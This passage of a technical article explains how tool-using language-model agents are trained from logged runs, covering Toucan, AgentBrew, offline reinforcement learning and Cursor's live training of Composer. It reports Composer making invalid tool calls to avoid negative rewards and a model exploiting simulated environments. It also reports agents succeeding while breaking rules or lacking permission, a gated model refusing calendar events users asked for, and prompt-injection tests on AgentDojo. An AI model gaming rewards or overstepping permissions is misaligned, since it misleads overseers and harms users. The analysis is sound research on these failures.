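The largest model narrowly beat GPT-4.5-Preview on BFCL V3, by 70.45 to 70.32. Some scores fell, including the 7B model's on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, which dropped from 16.7 to 10.5. The models improved on MCP-Universe, which uses 11 real servers, most of which were left out of the training data because of the configuration they need.

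Successful tool calls alone weren't enough to train the model well. When the team trained the 14B model only on the basic single-turn runs, its score for recognising that no available tool fits a request fell from 68.5 to 46.9, and its score on the retail tasks in τ-bench fell from 44.5 to 37.0. Adding the runs without tool calls raised the first score to 77.9. The retail score passed its starting level only after the team added multi-turn conversations.

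### How much the check contributes

Xu and colleagues didn't train a model on unfiltered runs for comparison, so we can't tell how much of their gains came from the filters. Other experiments included this comparison and found effects of different sizes. In *AgentTuning* (2023), filtering by reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.34 to 1.96 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.47 to 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a larger effect. GLM-4.6's average score was 0.405 before fine-tuning, 0.205 after fine-tuning on unfiltered runs from 1,181 tasks, and 0.421 after fine-tuning on filtered runs.

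By contrast, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) found that, in a dataset of about 66,000 examples, removing software-repair runs that failed their tests made almost no difference. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, assembled 100,000 runs without checking at this stage whether they had succeeded, and removed only those with fewer than five turns. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the result averaged 44.8% on seven agent tests, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model trained on open data.

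One possible reason is that a failed run can still consist mostly of good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes, based on 20 runs read by hand. Its method uses a second model to mark which steps are worth training on. This is a rough version of the per-action credit that the AgentBrew study compares with rejection sampling on real applications. That reason doesn't explain why unfiltered data hurt GLM-4.6 so much, since GLM-4.6 isn't a weak model. The tasks may matter as much as the model that attempts them.

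Filtering can also remove useful mistakes. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that failed installations and abandoned repairs show how to recover from an error, and that keeping only successful runs can discard these examples. Toucan's rule against failed tool responses probably discards some of them too.

### What a kept run costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a developer needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one kept run. At a 10% success rate that is ten attempts, and if each attempt makes twelve calls, one kept run costs 120 executed calls. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

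$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate | Attempts per kept run | Calls per kept run | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 24 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 120 | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,200 | 8% | 299 |

At a 10% success rate, building a set as large as Toucan's fine-tuning data would take about 14.3 million calls, of which 12.9 million would belong to discarded runs. Toucan probably took far fewer calls, because its acting models were capable and many of its tasks were easy.

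An average success rate can greatly understate how many attempts are needed. Suppose half the tasks have a 19% success rate and the other half 1%. The average is still 10%, but getting one good run for every task takes an average of about 53 attempts per task, compared with 10 if every task had a 10% success rate. If the developer gives every task the same number of attempts, 95% of the kept runs come from the easier half. Developers can also raise the pass rate by making the tasks easier. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise Toucan and similar datasets for this, because their tasks often spell out each requirement and step, unlike the short, vague requests people really make.

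Checking a run in parts greatly reduces the number of calls needed to get a successful run. The method in *WEFT* (2026) splits a long job into smaller tasks and checks each one. If a part fails, the system restores the conversation, database and files to their state before that part and retries only that part. Suppose the twelve calls form three parts of four calls, and each part has a 46% chance of passing. The chance that all three pass on the first try is still about 10%, but retrying only the failed parts reduces the expected number of calls per successful run from 120 to about 26. The developer needs a separate check for every part and an environment that can be restored to an earlier state.

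### Discarded runs still happened

Rejecting a run removes it from the training data but doesn't undo its actions, such as sending an email. At a 10% success rate, nine in ten executed calls belong to runs that the developer will discard, and those runs are the most likely to have done damage. In the calendar example, the kept data would contain two clean deletions of entry 204 but no record that five of the other six runs deleted a real meeting.

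Toucan avoided most of this danger by excluding servers that need credentials, so an agent couldn't log in to a person's account and delete their meetings. The team did this for easy access and reproducibility, not safety, and they note that it also excluded widely used services such as Notion and GitHub. Some of the remaining servers still do more than harmless lookups. The 25 hand-picked servers include one that controls a web browser, one that runs code and one for hotel booking. IBM Research's announcement, *Toucan*, lists scheduling a meeting with colleagues and sending out invitations among the scenarios. The colleagues are presumably invented, but an invented email address can belong to a real person. The published procedure doesn't include resetting a server after a failed run.

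WEFT's restore step can undo such changes, but only inside an environment the developer controls. On a live service, protection has to come before the call. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program called a gate to check each proposed call against written rules and refuse any that break them, such as a payment to a recipient the user never named. Yu tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in the text that tools return. With the gate on, no attack succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter model, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 35.5% to 32.2%.

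### Bad runs that pass

Even a fairly accurate check can let through a lot of bad data if most attempts fail. Suppose it passes 95% of good runs and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds on half its attempts, 5% of the kept runs are bad. That share rises to 32% if the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and to 84% if it succeeds 1% of the time. Sampling until something passes doesn't help. If the agent can't do a task at all, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one wrong run that passes.

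Real checks can be worse than this. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 of the web-browsing runs that human annotators had labelled successful and found that 8 had failed. In one of these, the task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item with a mobile screenshot.

In Toucan's final check, a language model read the conversation but did not independently check what had changed on the server. The team compared language models' ratings of tasks with human ratings on 50 examples, but reported no such comparison for the ratings of runs. A developer can at least estimate the error rate by having people review a random sample of the kept runs.

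### Good results by harmful means

A run can pass an accurate check of its result and still be a bad example to imitate. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome, but 254 of these broke at least one rule, including 164 in which the agent lacked a necessary permission. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones, so a developer who collects successful runs on difficult tasks may also collect many violations.

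Not every violation is harmful. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs with perfect scores. But across all runs from the same model, most violations were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the rules without necessarily affecting the customer.

Toucan doesn't instruct its judge to check whether the agent had permission or changed something it shouldn't have. An agent might even score higher on conciseness by deleting a calendar entry without opening it first.

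The obvious fix is to check the agent's conduct as well as the outcome. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a reviewing model to exclude runs in which the agent used leaked answers or bypassed the intended interface, even if the run succeeded. Yu measured how much a conduct check adds. Of 570 successful training runs on AgentDojo, 71 contained a call that the gate would refuse. In 26 of those 71, the gate was wrong because the user had asked for the action. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model broke a rule on new tasks with the gate off.

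| Training | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Successful runs only | 30.8% |
| Successful runs without violations | 28.8% |
| The same, then DPO against runs with violations | 10.3% |
| The same, then DPO against failed runs without violations | 31.9% |

The conduct filter added only two points, partly because most successful runs were already clean. Filtering also can't directly teach the model to avoid a forbidden call, since the rejected runs have no effect on the update. The large drop came when Yu used the rejected runs as the worse half of preference pairs, each cut off right after the forbidden call. The violations seem to have made the difference, because DPO with other failures didn't help (last row).

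Part of this improvement came from avoiding tools altogether. In the travel tasks, the trained model stopped creating calendar events, even when the user asked for one. Its success rate on travel tasks that required a new calendar event fell from 64.3% to zero.

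## AgentBrew: learning from a fixed log of real tool calls

Rejection sampling needs tasks to attempt and a check on each result. A company that wants an agent for its own workspace or database often has neither. It also rarely has an accurate simulator, and it can't let a half-trained agent make live calls indefinitely. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent under all these limits. It runs the agent on the real application for one round, then trains only on the resulting log. It keeps most of the failed runs, because a run that fails its own task may still contain good steps towards a different one.

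### One round of live calls

The experiments use three applications that offer their tools through MCP: GitHub with 41 tools, the note-taking and database service Notion with 19, and the database system PostgreSQL with 9. Lyu and colleagues first filled them with 200 public code repositories, 180 Notion templates and 145 databases from existing benchmarks. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, then wrote the tasks, attempted them and processed the log. The method also trains this same model.

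Qwen3-32B used the tool descriptions to list 41 categories of work, such as fixing a bug in a copied repository or moving data between tables. Before writing each task, it made one read-only call to find real names, such as a table's columns, so that the task wouldn't refer to a page or file that doesn't exist. It then attempted the tasks. Lyu and colleagues discarded runs that reached the turn limit, which mostly repeated failing calls, and kept all the others without checking whether they had succeeded. The log has about 2,500 runs on GitHub, 2,500 on Notion and 3,500 on PostgreSQL.

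### Changing the request to fit the run

Most of these runs didn't complete their tasks. Training on them unchanged would teach the model to answer a request with actions that don't fulfil it. AgentBrew keeps the actions and changes the request so that the actions fulfil it. This technique, called *hindsight relabelling*, comes from older work in reinforcement learning. For example, a robot arm that misses its target still provides an example of how to reach the place where it stopped.

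The method first deletes the agent's written reasoning, which may include claims of success that the tool's response contradicts. It then lists the changes that went through, such as pages created or rows inserted. Qwen3-32B receives this list, the calls with their results, and the original request, which it edits to cover only what the run achieved. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to remove the duplicate budget review and email the guests the correct time. If the assistant deletes entry 204 but the email call fails, the revised request covers only the deletion.

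A relabelling model can make mistakes, so *AgentHER* (2026) adds a second model that accepts a new request only if the record supports every claim in it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelling to build a written knowledge base instead of changing the model's weights, and reports higher success rates on all its benchmarks. But it runs the agent again on the relabelled tasks, which AgentBrew is designed to avoid. AgentBrew has no separate checker and relies on its scores for individual actions to limit the harm from bad relabelling.

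### Credit for each action

Even when the revised request fits a run, some of the run's steps are wasted. *VICT* (2026) points out that methods such as GRPO don't determine which steps deserve credit. AgentBrew assigns credit by measuring how much each call and its result help a model guess the revised request. Toolformer filtered calls in a similar way, but it measured whether a tool's result made the text after it easier to predict.

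The measure is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more probable one thing becomes once another is known:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\hat I;\bar\tau)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I\mid\bar\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I)}.$$

Here $\hat I$ is the revised request, $\bar\tau$ is the sequence of calls and results, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is Qwen3-32B before training. Let $L_t$ be the negative log probability of the request after the model has seen the first $t$ steps, with $L_0$ for no steps at all. The credit for step $t$ is the drop in this loss:

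$$w_t=L_{t-1}-L_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t=L_0-L_T=\mathrm{PMI}(\hat I;\bar\tau).$$

All the intermediate losses cancel in the sum, so the credits add up exactly to the information in the whole run. AgentBrew then sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the largest in each run is 2:

$$\tilde w_t=2\cdot\frac{\max(w_t,0)}{\max_j\max(w_j,0)}.$$

The last stage is supervised fine-tuning, with each action $a_t$ weighted by $\tilde w_t$. The loss for a run is $-\sum_t\tilde w_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\hat I,s_t)$, where $s_t$ is everything that happened before the action.

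For the calendar run above, suppose the revised request is "Delete the duplicate budget review on Tuesday" and its loss starts at 40.

| Step | Result | Loss afterwards | Credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "budget review" | Three entries | 24 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Open entry 131 | Thursday's meeting | 25 | −1 | 0 |
| Delete entry 204 | Entry deleted | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Email the guests | Error | 6 | −1 | 0 |

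The credits add up to 34, the total drop from 40 to 6. The model learns to search and to delete 204, and learns nothing from the failed email.

It also learns nothing from opening an entry before deciding what to delete. A careful agent would open 118 and 204 to see which was the real meeting, but reading them may earn little credit if their details don't appear in the request. Lyu and colleagues argue that when a step adds uncertainty, the later step that resolves it captures any value the first one had. This is true of the total, but the training weight then goes to the later step, so training doesn't encourage the policy to look first.

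The rescaling also seems to remove much of the protection against badly revised requests before training starts. Lyu and colleagues say that low credits provide this protection, and when they had GPT-5 sort the runs by whether the request fitted, the mismatched runs did have lower credits. But after rescaling, a run with credits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has weights of 2, 1 and 0, the same as a run with credits of 20, 10 and 0. Under the published formula, only runs with no positive credit drop out.

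### Results on three applications

The test tasks come from two existing benchmarks, whose programs inspect the application's state after each run. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and its last column gives the average partial score, which includes credit for partly completed tasks.

| Model | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL | Average | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10.7 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 49.0 |
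| + fine-tuning on the raw log | 14.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 48.1 |
| + Toucan's data | 17.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 44.8 |
| + rejection sampling | 17.8 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.3 | 48.4 |
| + AgentBrew | 21.4 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 44.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 80.8 |

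AgentBrew roughly doubles the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, raising it above that of a model seven times its size. AgentBrew's row contains an error, because its three accuracies average 19.8, not the printed 18.2. The printed average would be correct if the PostgreSQL figure were 19.0.

The tests are also small. The percentages fit sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks. If those sizes are right, AgentBrew completed 14 or 15 of the 77 tasks, the untrained model completed 7, and rejection sampling and Toucan completed 9 each. AgentBrew's lead of five or six tasks over rejection sampling and Toucan could easily be chance. The partial scores are better evidence, since AgentBrew raised the average partial score by almost ten points while the three other kinds of training lowered it.

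Rejection sampling did badly partly because it had no good way to check the runs. Lyu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and on Notion it rejected nearly every run, which left too little to train on. The comparison is fair for an application without a verifier, but it doesn't show which method a developer with a reliable verifier should choose.

The three proprietary models at the bottom of the table completed far more tasks without training on this log. A developer who can afford one of them would gain much more by switching models than by using AgentBrew. The method might improve a stronger model too, but Lyu and colleagues tried it only on Qwen3-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. After training on the larger model's log, the smaller one went from completing 8.7% of tasks to 20.2%, about as many as the larger one completed. So the log can be used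 to train another model without more tool calls.

On Notion, the published results allow a rough separation of the method's two main ideas. The figures are partial scores.

| | Equal weight for every action | PMI weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Revised requests | 61.6 | 70.1 |

The weights contributed more than the relabelling, and the two worked best together. Asking Qwen3-32B to grade its own actions gave 54.7, worse than no grading. Lyu and colleagues also ranked the Notion runs by quality and trained on growing shares of them. The best 15% gave a partial score of 61.7, the best 75% gave 67.1 and the full set gave 70.1. Adding the worst quarter therefore still helped, although adding the same number of good runs might have helped more.

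### When the log includes rewards

AgentBrew uses no rewards. If a log records how well each run went, a developer can use offline reinforcement learning, a field older than language-model agents. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the field's central difficulty as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the logged behavior has to do something different from what the log shows.

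Many of its methods train a *value function*. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V(s)$ estimates the total from $s$ onwards, before the choice of action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation, $a'$ the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. Estimating values this way can combine parts of different runs. If one run finds the duplicate entry and then fails, while another starts from the same search results and succeeds, the second run's reward raises the estimated value of the search in the first.

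The problem is that $a'$ may be an action that nobody tried. The old assistant always deleted the lower-numbered of two duplicates, so its log can't show whether deleting 204 would tidy the calendar or wipe out an important meeting. A neural network will still produce a value for deleting 204, based on calls it treats as similar. A language model may estimate this value well from its general knowledge, but the log can't confirm the estimate.

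Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes these errors worse, because it favours actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose five untried calls each have a true value of 0.2, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.55. An agent that learns online would try that call, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't make that correction, and the update above passes the error back to earlier steps. In the tutorial's experiment with a simulated running robot, performance rose and then fell sharply as offline training continued. A larger log did not generally prevent the fall.

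### Why importance weights explode

Another approach is to reweight the logged runs so that they represent the new policy. Each run counts in proportion to how much likelier the new policy $\pi_\theta$ is to produce it than the old policy $\pi_\beta$ was:

$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This *importance weighting* gives the right answer on average, but the product can become enormous. Suppose the old policy takes one kind of action 40% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. A run with ten such actions has a weight of $1.5^{10}\approx 58$. The old policy produces such a run only about once in 9,500 runs, so a log of 2,500 probably has none. If the log does have one, it counts as much as 58 ordinary runs. A run with ten of the alternative actions has a weight of 0.017 and hardly counts.

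The problem grows quickly as runs get longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights is 2.8 for runs of four steps and 5.8 billion for runs of 64. The problem is worse for language models because they choose every token separately. If the new policy is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000.

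In practice, developers accept some error to gain stability. They may cap the ratios, which *EPIC* (2026) describes as adding a controlled bias to reduce the variance. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token. This keeps the variance low, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it leaves out the correction for the preceding text. Reweighting cannot help if the old policy never took the action, because there is no run to reweight.

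### Methods that stay close to the log

Because of these problems, successful offline methods usually keep the new policy near the old one. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, look for the policy that improves most on the logged behaviour $\mu$ while staying within a set distance of it. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

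where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the result was than the value function predicted, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. It has the same form as the best policy in DPO, with the logged behaviour in place of the reference model. If the log gives an action zero probability, so does this policy.

Training is then supervised fine-tuning with each logged action weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. Peng and colleagues cap the weights, which can occasionally become very large. AgentBrew's loss looks almost identical, but its weights use PMI instead of the advantage. The advantage measures how much an action improved the outcome, while PMI measures how much the action reveals about what the outcome was, so even a disastrous deletion can have a high PMI.

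Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the value function pessimistic. They add a penalty to its usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

This lowers the estimates for actions the new policy $\pi$ would choose and raises them for actions in the log. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very likely to be no higher than its true value. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears in the log at least occasionally. On simulated control tasks, the method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier ones. However, the penalty applies to unfamiliar actions, whether or not they are dangerous. It discourages the assistant from deleting 204 for the first time, but not from repeating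 a harmful action that is common in the log and doesn't reduce the reward.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function, $V$, that never has to evaluate an unlogged action. The training loss for $V$ penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. In the best setting, the penalty for underestimates is nine times as heavy. With that setting, if the log contains two actions worth 1 and 0 equally often, $V$ settles at 0.9 instead of the average, 0.5. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the complete method scored 75.2 on unfamiliar tasks in a text-based science laboratory, compared with 51.9 for ETO.

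The value function doesn't account for all of that gap, because imitating the prepared demonstrations alone beat earlier methods. Zhen and colleagues also needed expert demonstrations split into subtasks, and a reward for completing each one. Hong (2025) warns in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* that such methods depend heavily on how accurate the value estimates are.

### HarnessMDP: the same kind of weights, with rewards

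*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies advantage weighting to a log of agent runs to train a small controller, leaving the language model unchanged. The controller chooses the next type of operation from seven options, including calling a tool, checking the work, revising it and submitting it. The language model then carries out the operation.

AgentBrew computes each run's advantage by subtracting the average score of all logged runs at the same task, instead of training a value function. Suppose four runs score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. With $\beta=0.2$, the weights $e^{A/\beta}$ are 7.4, 1, 0.61 and 0.22. The best run counts over 30 times as much as the worst, but the controller still imitates the worst one slightly. As in GRPO, every step in a run gets the same weight.

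AgentBrew separates useful steps from useless ones within a run, but doesn't measure whether the run turned out well. HarnessMDP requires a score for every run and several runs of each task, and AgentBrew's log provides neither.

The average score rose by 18.2 points on a retail customer-service test, 13.2 on a database test and 10.0 on coding. Across the six kinds of task that Yi and Song built, which include coding, the mean gain was only 2.0 points, and scores fell slightly on three of them. Plain imitation of the log lowered the score on five of the six, probably because the log includes many poor exploratory runs. The same scoring procedure produced both the training rewards and the test results, so some of the gains may reflect quirks of that procedure.

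The controller learned one useful habit, checking its work before submitting, without any specific reward for it. It did this in 113 of 1,080 test runs, compared with 1 for the original system. It could learn this only because some logged runs included a check. Yi and Song state that their method can strengthen patterns already in the log but can't directly learn strategies outside it.

### How safe is training on a log?

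Once the log exists, a developer can repeat AgentBrew's training with different settings, or remove dangerous runs first, without making another live call.

In AgentBrew, the untrained model makes all the calls that produce the log, whereas in online training the policy may become more careful as it learns. At ten calls per run and the earlier example's rate of one destructive call in 10,000, the 8,500 runs would include 8.5 destructive calls on average. Lyu and colleagues reduced the danger by using public repositories, templates and benchmark databases instead of a company's own data. They also told the model to write only tasks whose changes affect resources the user owns, such as a new or copied repository, but this doesn't prevent the agent from deleting something else by mistake while attempting a task. They report no count of unintended changes.

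Relabelling can also hide harm that did happen. Suppose the assistant deletes 118, the real meeting with twelve guests. A good relabelling would change the request to "Delete Tuesday's budget review with the twelve guests", which makes the call correct. But the relabelling model is prompted to make minimal edits, so it could easily leave "Remove the duplicate budget review" unchanged. The deletion would then probably receive a high weight as an example of removing a duplicate. Because weights are never negative, training never directly discourages harmful calls, although Yu found that discouraging them directly reduced violations far more than filtering did.

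The trained policy will also make mistakes that aren't in the log. One wrong call can lead to a situation the logged agent never met, where further errors are more likely. The offline learning tutorial cites a theorem that bounds the number of mistakes for a policy that imitates a log of only correct actions. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in familiar situations, the best guarantee for a run of $H$ steps is on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes. This drops to the order of $H\varepsilon$ if the training data also covers the situations that the policy itself gets into. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the two bounds are 4 and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring constants.

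Reweighting the old log is too unreliable to predict how often the new policy will cause damage, so a developer has to run the policy to measure this. Even if all 77 benchmark runs finished without a destructive call, the true share of runs containing one could still be as high as about 4%. More tests on a copy of the application would give a better estimate, but the companies AgentBrew is meant for may not have a faithful copy.

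Lyu and colleagues suggest applying the method to records of people using an application for their ordinary work. This would remove the risk of collecting the log, because those people would have made the same changes anyway. Such records contain no written requests, but relabelling could supply them. However, if an employee deleted the wrong meeting by accident, the relabelling model would probably describe the deletion as intentional.

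## Composer: training on a coding agent's live use

AgentBrew collects one log and then stops making live calls. A company whose agent already has many users can keep collecting data, because every request produces a new run and the user's reaction gives some idea of how well it went. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. The agent's calls run on users' own files and computers.

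### Simulated sessions come first

A new model can't begin with live training. People won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback, says Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Before live training, Cursor trained Composer 2 in reconstructed coding sessions. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in virtual machines, with almost the same tools as the editor. The agent could edit files, run shell commands and search the web, while a proxy controlled its internet access to limit effects outside the virtual machine.

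The reward measured whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor added penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty grew with the length of the run, including both text and tool calls. It grew more slowly as runs got longer, so an unnecessary call reduced the reward more on a short task than on one that needed hundreds of calls.

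Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a test built from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%.

### The user is harder to copy than the computer

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the second stage, training on live use, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They argue that the person is the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. A virtual machine can run the same commands as a programmer's laptop, but the programmer also chooses what to ask for and judges the result. Real requests tend to be short and vague. The median task description in CursorBench has 390 characters, while the medians for the public tests Cursor compared it with range from 1,185 to 3,055.

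A developer could have a language model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most simulated users gave more information at once and complained less, which made them easier to deal with. Only 1% of messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's.

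The automatic reward in that test also differed from people's judgments. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Their participants were also role-playing, with no real order or booking at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

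Training on live use avoids these errors because the users are real. Cassano also describes how the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. Training on live use removes this mismatch too.

### One cycle in five hours

Each cycle begins with a version of the model, called a *checkpoint*, already serving users. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and computes an update to all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on CursorBench and other tests to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

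Cursor hasn't published the formula for the live reward, but it may resemble two measures that Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The company uses these measures to compare versions of the software around the model. The first is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. A request for the next feature suggests satisfaction, and a pasted error report suggests the opposite.

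These signals are weak. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback from real coding work as noisy, delayed and sparse. Live training also allows only one attempt at each request, whereas a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. With a single attempt there is no group mean to subtract, so a good result may only mean that the request was easy or the user was easily pleased. Cursor therefore needs very large batches to average out these differences.

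### Why the data has to be fresh

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy produced the runs. Once an update changes the weights, the recorded reactions are to an older model's behaviour. Data from the current version is called *on-policy*, and Cursor's short cycle keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy.

Suppose a checkpoint asks too few questions, and users react well when it does ask. The update makes questions more common. If Cursor reused the same interactions for several more updates, each would push the model to ask still more, because the data was collected when questions were rare. Only interactions with the new checkpoint can show that it now asks too many. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Reweighting the old interactions to correct for this would bring back the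 unstable weights that make long logged runs hard to use.

Cassano says that live training, which uses fresh data, leaves processors idle for long periods while Cursor waits for users' reactions. In the simulated stage, Cursor keeps its processors busy by accepting slightly old data. It limits the mismatch between that data and the current model by sending new weights to the agents, even in the middle of a run.

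The cycle may also need to be longer. At the time of the post, users typically reacted within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get feedback less often, though Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer because the user will be judging finished work.

### Small gains on three measures

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users (an A/B test). The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, the new figure would be 81.8%. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which helped run the training, calls live training the "cherry on top" of the simulated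 stage.

The first measure can improve even if the agent becomes less useful. Suppose the agent makes one edit for each of 100 requests, and users keep 63 of the 70 routine edits and 15 of the 30 risky ones, or 78% overall. If the agent stops attempting risky edits, the rate rises to 90%, but users keep only 63 edits. Latency could fall too, since asking a question takes less time than changing several files.

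An edit can also persist because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. If someone finds a security flaw a week later, dozens of updates may already have rewarded similar code. A user who gives up and leaves sends no dissatisfied message. Damage outside the code, such as a deleted folder, doesn't affect whether edits persist. Rare disasters also hardly affect an average. If one session in 10,000 destroyed a database, the rate of dissatisfied messages would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points.

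### Breaking a call to avoid a bad score

At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid negative rewards.

Cursor hasn't published the rewards involved, but simple ones show the incentive. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward for a real attempt is

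$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1.$$

This is below zero whenever $p$ is below one half, so on those tasks a broken call scores better than trying.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Discarding broken calls from the training data can teach the model to make more of them. If real attempts have a 20% chance of success, five attempts bring on average one reward of +1 and four of −1, so training makes real attempts less likely. Broken calls don't enter the update, so they receive no penalty and become more likely as real attempts become less likely.

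The threshold can be higher than one half. Many training methods subtract the average reward before each update, so a discarded example in effect receives the average instead of zero. If Composer succeeded on 80% of all requests, the average reward for real attempts would be 0.6, and breaking the call would have a higher expected reward than a real attempt on any task with less than an 80% chance of success.

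Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. A broken call now earns a reward of −1, so it is never better than an attempt, and is equally good only if the attempt is certain to fail. Toucan's filters also discard runs with failed tool calls, but the Toucan team wasn't training the models that produced those runs, so the models couldn't adapt to the rule.

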